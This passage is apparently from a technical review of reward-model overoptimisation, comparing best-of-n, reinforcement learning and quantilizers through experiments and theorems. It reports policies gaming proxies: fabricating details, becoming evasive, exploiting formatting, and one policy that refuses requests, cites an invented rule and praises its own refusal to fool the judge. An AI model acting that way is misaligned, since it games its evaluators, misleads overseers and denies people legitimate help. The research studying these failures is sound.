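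When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Drift that raises neither score has no effect on such a plot. Reinforcement learning still had a larger gap between proxy and gold at first, and later reached a higher peak gold score. The researchers concluded that KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

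A policy can even exploit the proxy more while diverging less from the base policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three responses that the base policy produces equally often, all with a true value of 0. The proxy wrongly scores the second at 1. One policy produces the three with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, which is 0.28 nats from the base policy. Another produces the overrated response 40% of the time and is only 0.013 nats away. The average proxy score, which is entirely error, is 0.15 for the first policy and 0.40 for the second.

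### One proxy under several methods

Wahi also worked through a model with five possible responses, small enough to calculate every result exactly. It has two alternative proxies. Proxy A overrates rare responses, and proxy B overrates the most common one.

| Response | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
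| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Wahi represented weight optimisation by exponential tilting, with λ up to 20. This is the idealised form of reinforcement learning that Aouad and colleagues also used. Selection was best-of-n, with n up to 4,096, and prompting was a single adjustable setting that shifts probability, within limits, towards one end of the list or the other. Real training and real prompts are more complicated, but the model isolates how the form of a method interacts with the location of an error.

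The average true value under the base policy is 0.31. The next table shows what each method does to it, with a quantilizer added for comparison:

| Method | Proxy A, best setting | Proxy A, strongest setting | Proxy B, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight optimisation | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Quantilizer | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

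With proxy A, best-of-n does best at n = 8 and concentrates on response e at larger n. Prompting avoids most of the damage because its range is too limited to put all the probability on e. The quantilizer does best at q = 0.2, where the cut-off happens to fall just below the most valuable response. With proxy B, none of these restrictions helps. Even best-of-2 lowers the true value from 0.31 to 0.18, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 returns the worthless response every time. Capping the density ratio protects against errors on rare responses, but a common response can receive all the probability without exceeding the cap.

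Wahi describes a similar problem caused by prompting in a production system. An automatically revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### What policies learn from different proxies

In real training the policy has to discover the proxy's errors, and Wang and colleagues examined which ones it finds. For reinforcement learning, they trained policies from two of their three model families, Qwen and Llama, against a proxy from each of the two, with three runs per pairing. They trained the Qwen proxy on less data so that both proxies chose the better response in about 80% of held-out comparisons.

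After 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. This unmatched share was 41% and 43% for the Qwen policies, and 61% and 66% for the Llama policies. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker Llama starting policy, which left less real improvement to find. In one Qwen run, the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% by the end. The gold score was flat from about step 370, so nearly all of the later gain in proxy score was error.

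The two proxies led to opposite failures. When asked about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen proxy made up details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% and 95% for the starting policies. This proxy tended to score invented details above an honest admission of ignorance. Policies trained against the Llama proxy became evasive, leaving 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was the same for both proxies, so it did not reveal this difference.

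Reinforcement learning also exploited an error in the proxy that best-of-n did not. By the end of training a Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy, headings, lists and other formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain. The researchers measured this by removing the formatting and rescoring the text. The formatting share was still negative at step 100, and best-of-n selection from the starting policy showed no such effect. A best-of-n experiment can therefore understate how much reinforcement learning will exploit the same proxy.

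### When the gold score falls

The gold score falls in some other recent experiments. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The language model GPT-4o mini acted as the proxy, checking each response against the rubric. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical prompts and tested it every 20 steps on 1,000 prompts from a separate benchmark, HealthBench-Hard. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as the gold judge and graded the same answers.

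The gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

Unlike in the original gold-versus-proxy design, the proxy here did not learn from the gold judge's labels. The gold judge also makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge would shift that judge's curve but would not make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises. They cannot rule out a bias that changes as the policy changes.

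Their remedy is to leave out randomly chosen criteria at every training step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion is not rewarded every time. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored against the same reduced list, which keeps their scores comparable. With about half the criteria left out, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% on the medical benchmark, compared with 28.2% using the full list, and 57.4% on the science benchmark, compared with 50.4%. The medical peak barely changed, at 31.5%, so a developer who knew when to stop training would have gained little from the method on that benchmark. Almost every setting had only one training run, which makes the two-point medical difference especially uncertain.

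Sometimes the gold score keeps rising for the wrong reason. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a 120-billion-parameter language model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. When the smaller judges returned a score directly, every policy's gold score eventually fell, and making these judges larger only delayed the decline. When the smaller judges instead learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, the gold score kept rising, and rose rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

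The researchers read the responses and found that one of these policies had learned to fool the gold judge. The policy refused the request, cited an invented rule against it and added an assessment praising the refusal. The same strategy worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. Best-of-n would be very unlikely to produce such a response, because the base policy would almost never write one.

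### The effect of a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues tested the usual penalty on KL divergence from the base policy at several strengths, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so its effect on the gold score was like stopping the unpenalised run early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. For this reason, they used no penalty in their other experiments.

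They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, most of which they had left at their defaults. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty for moving away from the base policy, and they did not know why.

Later results are mixed. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not prevent the gold score from falling. Wang and colleagues think their penalty explains why the gold score levelled off instead of falling. When they made it five times weaker, the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties. This is weak evidence, because they ran each of these settings only once and the drop in their standard runs ranged from 0 to 0.10. The result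 would also fit the early-stopping account, since a strong penalty can keep a policy from reaching the point where the gold score declines.

Other ways of constraining training may do better. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that policies often exploit sharp peaks in the proxy score, where a slight change to a response changes its score a great deal. They therefore penalise the size of the policy gradient, a measure of how steeply the expected proxy score changes as the policy's weights change:

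$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat{r}(x,y)] - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the proxy score, J is its expected value and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty worked better than a KL penalty across several tasks, including one in which a small language model judged answers to mathematics problems. Resetting the reference point of the KL penalty during training, so that it restrains recent movement instead of total movement, also improved results on summarisation. If these findings hold up, the gold score depends on the route training takes, not just on how far the policy ends up from the base. However, Ackermann and colleagues do not show that the method avoids broad, flat regions where the proxy is wrong.

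### Retraining the proxy

As the policy changes, the proxy has to judge responses unlike those it learned from. Developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. Every round contributes the gain for a distance of d/k, so the total is

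$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k$$

Retraining over $k$ rounds therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gain. With α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and d = 4.5, two rounds would raise the gain from 0.90 to about 1.52 standard deviations.

The calculation assumes that α and β are the same in every round, and that the values of d, not the KL divergences, add up across rounds. It must fail for large k, because each round is then too short for the law to apply. The formula also implies, implausibly, that if every round continues to its own peak, the total gain is k times the gain from one round, with no diminishing returns.

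Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million and proxies with 70 or 160 million. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and it ended below its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

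Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided more data. Proxies trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy, so fresh data help even when the amount stays the same.

The most successful policies restarted from the base policy in every round, whereas the prediction assumes that each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This shows that training on a new proxy may not repair a policy already overoptimised against an old one. It is not an exact test of the formula, because the formula divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds and every round in the experiment was long enough to overoptimise.

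Wang and colleagues consulted the gold model during training instead of retraining the proxy. They checked a random fraction of responses, replaced each one's proxy score with its gold score, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. They set the size of the penalty in inverse proportion to the probability of a check. Independent judges preferred the final policy to the starting policy 66.6% of the time without checks, 67.2% when 2% of responses were checked, and 71.4% when 20% were. A run generated about 307,000 responses, so checking 20% required about 61,000 gold scores, nearly as many as the human judgements Stiennon and colleagues had collected to train their reward models.

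## Working out a quantilizer's gold score from best-of-n data

A best-of-n experiment produces a pool of responses to each prompt, with a proxy score and a gold score for every response. This pool is enough to work out the gold score a quantilizer would have achieved, because best-of-n and quantilization both choose among the base policy's responses using only their order by proxy score. This section calculates that score rather than reporting an experiment, and its worked example uses an invented pattern of proxy errors chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

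### One function for both rules

A response with a proxy rank u of 0.9 outscores 90% of the base policy's responses to the same prompt. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls u the calibrated reward and estimates it from samples drawn separately for each prompt. A policy's average u equals its win rate against the base policy, as scored by the proxy. Like the earlier derivation of best-of-n's KL divergence, the calculation assumes that no two responses tie, so every rank is equally likely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) also treats ranks as equally likely.

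Let g(u) be the average gold score of the base policy's responses at proxy rank u. With a perfect proxy, g rises from u = 0 to u = 1. With an imperfect one, it may flatten, dip or collapse near the top. An error that leaves the ranking unchanged, such as Wahi's example of a constant added to every score, doesn't affect either rule.

Many selection rules amount to reweighting the base policy's responses by a function of their proxy scores, as Hsu, Lei and Chen explain in *Best-of-Tails* (2026). For best-of-n and the quantilizer, the weight depends only on rank. Both rules therefore keep the base policy's mix of responses within a narrow band of ranks, and the average gold score in the band is still g(u). The rules differ only in how often they choose from each band.

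The rank of a best-of-n winner has density $n u^{n-1}$, so its expected gold score is

$$B(n) = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\, g(u)\, du$$

A quantilizer has density 1/q on the top fraction q and zero below it, which gives

$$Q(q) = \frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1} g(u)\, du$$

The quantilizer's gold score is the plain average of g over the ranks it keeps. The KL divergence of the quantilizer from the base policy is log(1/q). This follows from OpenAI's general rule that sampling from a chosen set gives a divergence equal to minus the logarithm of the set's probability.

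When the base policy often repeats an answer, that answer occupies an interval of tied ranks. Both integrals still give the correct average gold score, but the divergence can be smaller than the formula gives. In the two-answer example from Beirami and colleagues, a 0.1-quantilizer always returns the better answer, and its divergence is log 2 (0.69 nats) instead of log 10 (2.30 nats). When different answers tie at the cut-off, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities, which avoids an arbitrary choice.

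With a real pool of N responses, the estimate of Q(q) is the average gold score of the top qN by proxy score. The four responses from the earlier example have gold scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, listed from lowest to highest proxy score. Their average gold score is 0.50 for all four, 0.60 for the top three, 0.65 for the top two and 0.40 for the top one. Best-of-n on the same pool gave 0.50, 0.58, 0.53 and 0.40 for n from 1 to 4.

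Calculating the quantilizer's curve requires the individual scores in the pool, and a published best-of-n curve is not a good substitute for them. In principle the best-of-n curve determines g, since the values of B(n)/n are the moments of g. But each point on the curve averages over a wide range of ranks, so quite different versions of g produce almost the same curve, and recovering g from it greatly magnifies the noise.

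### When tightening stops helping

Making q smaller discards the lowest-ranked responses that the quantilizer still keeps. To see whether this raises the gold score, differentiate Q:

$$\frac{dQ}{dq} = \frac{g(1-q) - Q(q)}{q}$$

Here g(1 − q) is the gold score at the cut-off and Q(q) is the average of everything above it. Reducing q helps only while the responses at the cut-off are worse than the average of those kept. At an interior peak of a continuous g, the two are equal:

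$$g(1-q) = Q(q)$$

A designer can check this without estimating all of g. To decide between q = 0.2 and q = 0.1, for example, they can compare the responses ranked between 0.8 and 0.9 with those ranked above 0.9. The 0.2-quantilizer chooses from each group half the time, so tightening to 0.1 helps only if the upper group has the higher average gold score. Human judges could make this comparison without a gold model.

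The condition also explains why the best q can be much larger than the fraction of responses on which the proxy fails. A few very bad responses at the top lower the average gold score of the responses kept, and reducing q makes them a larger share of those responses. The gold score can therefore start to fall while the responses at the cut-off are still good.

### A worked example

Suppose the proxy is right about 99% of responses and badly wrong about the rest. Let g(u) = u up to rank 0.99, and let g = −1 in the top 1%. An average response from the base policy then scores 0.48. The integrals give

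$$B(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1} - \left(1 - 0.99^{\,n}\right)$$

and, as long as q is at least 0.01,

$$Q(q) = 1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{0.01995}{q}$$

In the formula for Q, the term q/2 is how much including lower-ranked responses reduces the score, and the last term is how much the bad 1% reduces it. The quantilizer's average gold score peaks at q = 0.2, where it equals the gold score at the cut-off, 0.800. Best-of-n peaks at n = 6, with a score of 0.740.

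Comparing quantilizers with best-of-n at other settings requires a rule for matching q to n. The next table matches best-of-10 with three quantilizers: one with the same KL divergence, one with the same average proxy score (using the rank as the score), and one with the same maximum density ratio.

| Rule | KL (nats) | Average proxy rank | Maximum density ratio | Chance of a bad response | Gold score |
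|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 0.909 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.718 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 1.40 | 0.877 | 4.1 | 4.1% | 0.796 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.182 | 1.70 | 0.909 | 5.5 | 5.5% | 0.799 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.950 | 10 | 10.0% | 0.751 |

The quantilizer has a higher gold score than best-of-10 in all three comparisons. At equal KL or equal average rank, this is because it returns bad responses about half as often. At an equal maximum density ratio, it returns them slightly more often but makes up for this by never choosing from the lower 90%, where best-of-10 gets about a third of its responses.

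With a maximum ratio of 100, the order reverses. Best-of-100 scores −0.275 and the 0.01-quantilizer scores −1, the worst possible result. The quantilizer's flat density was an advantage with a wider cut, but now it covers only the top 1%, which is the bad region. Best-of-100 still has a 37% chance of drawing nothing from that region. With q = 1/n, best-of-n is ahead from n = 18 onwards.

At n = 100, the quantilizer still does better under the other two standards, so which rule comes out ahead depends only on the standard used. The quantilizer scores 0.245 at the same KL (q = 0.027) and −0.017 at the same average rank (q = 0.020).

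### Choosing what to hold equal

A developer worried about losing the base policy's other abilities would compare the rules at equal KL divergence, because Beirami and colleagues treat a small divergence as a sign that the policy has kept them. Comparing at equal average proxy score is a natural choice for anyone following Gao and colleagues, who found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when plotted against proxy score.

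The maximum density ratio, which matters for the worst case, is 1/q for a quantilizer and n for best-of-n, though best-of-n reaches it only at the top rank. Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer therefore have the same guarantee that no outcome becomes more than ten times as likely as it is under the base policy.

Matching this ratio also roughly matches the amount of computation. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which generates responses until one reaches a set proxy score. If a fraction q of the base policy's responses reach it, the procedure is in effect a q-quantilizer, and it takes 1/q draws on average. A 0.1-quantilizer thus needs about ten draws, like best-of-10, provided that somebody has already found the right threshold for the prompt. (Drawing ten responses and returning the best is still best-of-10. To approximate a 0.1-quantilizer from a single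 batch, one could draw 100 and pick at random from the top ten.)

When the proxy is correct, Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n gives a better win rate than rewind-and-repeat at equal KL, while rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more for a given amount of computation. The worked example has the opposite result at equal KL because its proxy fails at the top. A few other patterns of error show how much this matters:

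| Pattern of proxy error | Best-of-10 | Quantilizer, equal KL (q = 0.246) | Quantilizer, equal maximum ratio (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, g(u) = u | 0.909 | 0.877 | 0.950 |
| Top 10% in reverse order | 0.899 | 0.877 | 0.950 |
| Top 1% scores −1 | 0.718 | 0.796 | 0.751 |
| Ranks 0.85 to 0.86 score −1 | 0.864 | 0.802 | 0.950 |

The equal-KL column follows from the shapes of the two densities. Compared with the matched quantilizer, best-of-10 chooses more often from the top 9.5% of ranks and from the ranks below 0.754, which the quantilizer discards. It chooses less often from the ranks in between. An error at the top therefore hurts best-of-10 more, while an error at rank 0.85 hurts the quantilizer more.

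The size of the proxy's error matters as well as where it falls in the ranking. Reversing the order of the top 10% has no effect on either quantilizer, since both keep that whole group and ignore the order within it. Best-of-10 scores slightly lower, but it stays ahead at equal KL because every response in the group is still good. In the third pattern, if the top 1% scored v instead of −1, the quantilizer would score higher at equal KL only if v were below about 0.41, which is worse than a typical response from the base policy.

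The last pattern also shows that the stopping condition identifies a peak, but not necessarily the highest one. As q shrinks, the gold score rises to 0.807 at q = 0.193 and falls to 0.801 by q = 0.15. It then rises to 0.930 at q = 0.14, once the cut-off has passed the bad band. A designer who stopped at the first decline would miss more than a third of the available gain.

### Best-of-n as a quantilizer with a random cut-off

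A closer relation between the two rules explains why the best quantilizer beat best-of-n with the best n in the example. In best-of-n, the runner-up is the response with the second-highest proxy score of the n drawn. Given the runner-up's rank among all possible responses, the winner is equally likely to be at any rank above it. Best-of-n therefore picks at random from the responses above a cut-off, as a quantilizer does, but the runner-up sets the cut-off by chance.

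The expected gold score of best-of-n is therefore an average of Q(q) over random values of q. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so some quantilizer does at least as well as the best choice of n, whatever the shape of g. The same holds for any rule whose density never falls as the proxy rank rises, because every such density is a mixture of quantilizers.

For best-of-10, the random q averages 2/11, or 0.182, the value that matched its average proxy rank in the example, but q varies a good deal. In about 9% of cases, the runner-up is above rank 0.95, so q is below 0.05 and the bad 1% gets more than a fifth of the probability. In about 5% of cases, q is above 0.4 and best-of-10 hardly selects at all. A quantilizer with q fixed near its best value avoids both extremes.

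A designer needs to know g to choose the best q, and one who guesses can do much worse than best-of-n, as the 0.01-quantilizer did. Best-of-n spreads the risk of a bad guess because its cut-off is random. The mathematical case for the quantilizer is strongest where somebody has measured gold scores along the proxy's ranking, but the original safety argument was meant for situations where nobody could measure them.

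The same kind of integral also covers exponential tilting, the idealised form of reinforcement learning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse it with a KL penalty of strength β. If the reward is the proxy rank itself, the density at rank u is proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$ and the gold score is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of this policy depends only on β. The win rate, however, depends heavily on where the proxy makes mistakes. They calculated the win rate for proxies that reverse the order of the best or worst responses, and found that errors among the best made it collapse as the divergence grew. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the optimal curve at moderate divergence, even though it misjudged all the rest.

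In the worked example, this idealised policy scores 0.701 at 1.40 nats, a little below best-of-10. Its density rises even more steeply at the very top, and it returns a bad response 10.5% of the time. Unlike the other two rules, it depends on the spacing of proxy scores as well as their order, so these figures would change if the reward were a raw score instead of a rank.

### Limits of the calculation

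The pool must be large enough to include responses at the ranks being studied. The highest-scoring of N responses has an expected rank of N/(N + 1), so a pool contains almost no information about g above roughly 1 − 1/N. Khalaf and colleagues used trained proxies to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, from a public dataset that already had gold scores. A 0.001-quantilizer would keep about 13 of these responses per prompt, or about 10,000 in total, which is enough to estimate the average gold score well. At q = 0.0001 it would keep about one per prompt, and smaller values of q would need a larger pool.

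Rare disasters are harder to estimate. If none of 12,600 responses to a prompt is disastrous, the base rate could still be as high as about 0.024% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A 0.1-quantilizer could raise this to about 0.24%, although the estimate from the pool would be zero. The density-ratio bound still holds, but it depends on a base rate that the pool cannot measure precisely.

Responses are ranked separately for each prompt. A single threshold on the raw proxy score would accept nearly every response to some prompts and none to others, so it would not give a q-quantilizer for each prompt. Averaging g over prompts gives the correct average gold score but can hide large differences between prompts. A smaller q may help on prompts where the proxy is reliable, but on others it may select mostly responses that the proxy overrates. A developer who chooses one q for all prompts gets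 the best compromise for the prompts in the pool, but that q may not suit a different set.

The calculation does not extend to policies trained by reinforcement learning in practice. PPO can make one response much more likely than another with the same proxy rank, for example because they differ in style, and the average gold score at that rank is then no longer g(u). PPO can also produce responses that no realistic pool contains. A gold curve from PPO therefore cannot be converted into a quantilizer's curve, even when the experiments used the same proxy and base policy.

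## Mathematical results on limiting selection by a proxy score

Finding the best q in the last section required knowing how the gold score changes along the proxy's ranking. Several theorems assume less, for example, only that the base policy rarely does harm, or that the proxy is usually right about ordinary responses. Their guarantees hold even in the worst case consistent with the assumption. A rule may do much better than its guarantee with a real proxy, so the theorems are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting gold scores.

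### The optimality theorem

Suppose a designer knows that the base policy's expected cost is at most k, but not which responses are costly. They want a rule whose expected cost is at most k/q, whichever responses turn out to be costly. A q-quantilizer meets this requirement by the 1/q bound. Taylor proved that no other rule that meets it has a higher expected proxy score, which MIRI describes as optimality among low-cost strategies.

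The proof starts by showing that any such rule must keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. Imagine a rule that makes some response y more than 1/q times as likely as it was. The costs might all fall on that response, with $c(y) = k/\pi_0(y)$ and no cost anywhere else. The base policy's expected cost is then exactly k, but the rule's expected cost is

$$\pi(y)\,c(y) = k\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} > \frac{k}{q}$$

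and the rule has broken the limit. With a cap of 1/q on every ratio, the way to get the highest proxy score is to give the top response as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This uses exactly the top fraction q of responses, so the result is a quantilizer.

Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so it has the same bound on expected harm as a 1/n-quantilizer, but it earns a lower proxy score on average. Its average proxy rank is $1 - 1/(n+1)$, compared with $1 - 1/(2n)$ for the quantilizer, so for large n it falls short of the top rank by almost twice as much. To match the 0.1-quantilizer's average rank of 0.95, best-of-n needs n = 19, which can make a bad response nearly 19 times as likely, compared with at most 10 times for the quantilizer.

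The theorem also gives a way to choose q. Let the true value of a response be its proxy score minus a hidden cost, and let the proxy score be the rank itself. The quantilizer's average true value is then at least

$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{k}{q}$$

which is highest at $q = \sqrt{2k}$. If k is 0.005, the best q is 0.1:

| Rule | Average proxy score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed true value |
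|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| Best-of-13 (the best n) | 0.929 | 0.065 | 0.864 |
| Maximiser | 1.000 | No limit | None |

The designer can do this without a gold model, but needs an upper limit on the base policy's average hidden cost. A moderate error in this limit does little harm. If k were really 0.02, four times the assumed value, the 0.1-quantilizer would still guarantee 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the best choice of q.

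### When to quantilize, imitate or maximise

Taylor's theorem assumes that the proxy misses only costs, and that these can be arbitrarily large. Other assumptions favour other rules.

Maximising can be best when hidden costs have a known ceiling. If no response in the example above has a hidden cost above 0.05, the maximiser guarantees a true value of 0.95, which is more than any quantilizer can guarantee. The 0.1-quantilizer has the better guarantee only if the ceiling is above 0.1.

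Hidden benefits cause a different problem, because a quantilizer may discard them. Suppose each response in the lower half of the proxy's ranking has a hidden benefit of 1,000, and each in the upper half has a hidden harm of 1,000. The two cancel out under the base policy, so its record looks harmless, but a 0.5-quantilizer keeps only the upper half and loses 1,000 on average. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, imitating the base policy is the only rule with any guarantee, since every other rule makes some responses rarer than they are under the base policy. If only the harms are limited, a quantilizer can lose as much as a maximiser, so the designer should either maximise or imitate. MIRI acknowledged a related weakness when announcing Taylor's paper: quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

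Imitation is also best when proxy scores barely differ between responses. If the scores ranged only from 0.99 to 1.00 and k were still 0.005, selection could gain at most 0.005 on average, and no quantilizer would have a better guarantee than the base policy.

Taylor's assumption seems reasonable for a model that answers questions. An answer with a high proxy score may do serious harm, for example by giving a wrong drug dose, but an answer with a low score seldom does as much good. The assumption is harder to defend for an agent that makes investments or sets policy, because a choice with a low score can turn out extremely well.

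The theorem concerns a single choice, but for many uses the bound also holds for a series of choices. If a model answers 1,000 prompts with a 0.1-quantilizer, and the total harm is the sum of the harms from each answer, the expected total is at most ten times the base policy's. The bound can fail when harm depends on a combination of answers, as when the model writes a malicious program in pieces.

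### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

Developers who limit how far a policy moves usually limit its KL divergence, which protects against rare responses much less than quantilization does. A policy with the same KL divergence as a 0.1-quantilizer could produce a response about 20% of the time even if the original policy produced it one time in a million.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a KL limit can fail to bound the proxy score. They treat the proxy score as the sum of the true value and an error, and ask how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. If the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any target score, however high, within any KL limit, however small.

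The construction raises the probability of exceeding a very high score t to c/t, so responses above t contribute at least c to the average score. For example, if the base policy exceeds t with probability $1/t^3$, t is one million and c is 10, the probability of exceeding a million rises from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$, and the average proxy score rises by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, because the new policy behaves almost exactly like the old one 99.999% of the time. However, the density ratio of the favoured responses is ten trillion. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise their probability only to $10^{-17}$.

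If the heavy tail comes entirely from error, then as the KL limit shrinks towards zero, the policy's true value tends to a level no higher than the base policy's, even while its proxy score grows without bound. Kwa and colleagues proved that such a policy exists and satisfies the KL limit, but they do not claim that training would find it. They expect the outcome in practice to depend on how training proceeds.

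Heavy-tailed error also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. The researchers studied a form of quantilization that picks at random among responses with a proxy score above a fixed threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted responses returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. An extremely high proxy score is then almost always the result of a huge error, so it carries almost no information about quality. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises indefinitely with the threshold. Tightening a quantilizer can therefore remove all the benefit of selection, although the density cap still limits the harm.

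Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies to real reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The larger model's scores for the Llama text and the smaller model's scores for random tokens were roughly normal, so neither set showed a heavy tail. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random tokens had one.

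They then searched directly for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats. That policy would raise the average score by only about 0.02, far less than ordinary selection gains at the same divergence.

This is moderately good evidence against heavy tails in these two models. A sample of 16,000 contains little information about anything rarer than one in several thousand, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. The researchers also measured proxy scores rather than errors, because they had no true values to subtract, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

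Light tails alone would not prevent overoptimisation either, because the theorem that rules it out for light-tailed error also requires the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. The noise is normal, averages zero at every level of quality, and has twice the standard deviation of the true values. Nearly all the highest proxy scores still belong to mediocre responses, and the benefit of selection disappears as the threshold rises. They think some dependence between error and true value explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, though they say OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

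### Guarantees when the proxy is accurate on average

Taylor's theorem uses no information about the proxy's accuracy. A developer often has some, from comparing the proxy with better judgements on a sample of ordinary responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what this information can guarantee. They measure accuracy by the mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared gap between the proxy score and the true score over the base policy's responses. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

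$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon^2)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constant factors, once n is large enough. Here C is the comparison policy's density ratio, averaged over the responses it produces. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows, because a larger n picks more often from the small part of the distribution where the proxy's errors may be concentrated.

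Suppose a proxy overrates its top 1% of responses by 0.1 each and scores the rest correctly. Its mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.1², or 0.0001, so ε is 0.01. Best-of-100 picks from the top 1% in 63% of cases, so on average the proxy overrates its choices by 0.063, not far below the bound's 0.1. A second proxy that overrates only its top 0.01% of responses, each by the full range of the scale, would have the same mean squared error. With this proxy, best-of-100 would rarely pick a bad response, but best-of-10,000 would pick one 63% of the time. A developer who knows only the mean squared error cannot tell the two proxies apart.

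Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can have a shortfall of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible rule guarantees a shortfall of at most order $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

Huang and colleagues designed a rule that achieves the lower figure. It gives each response the density ratio

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat{r}(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

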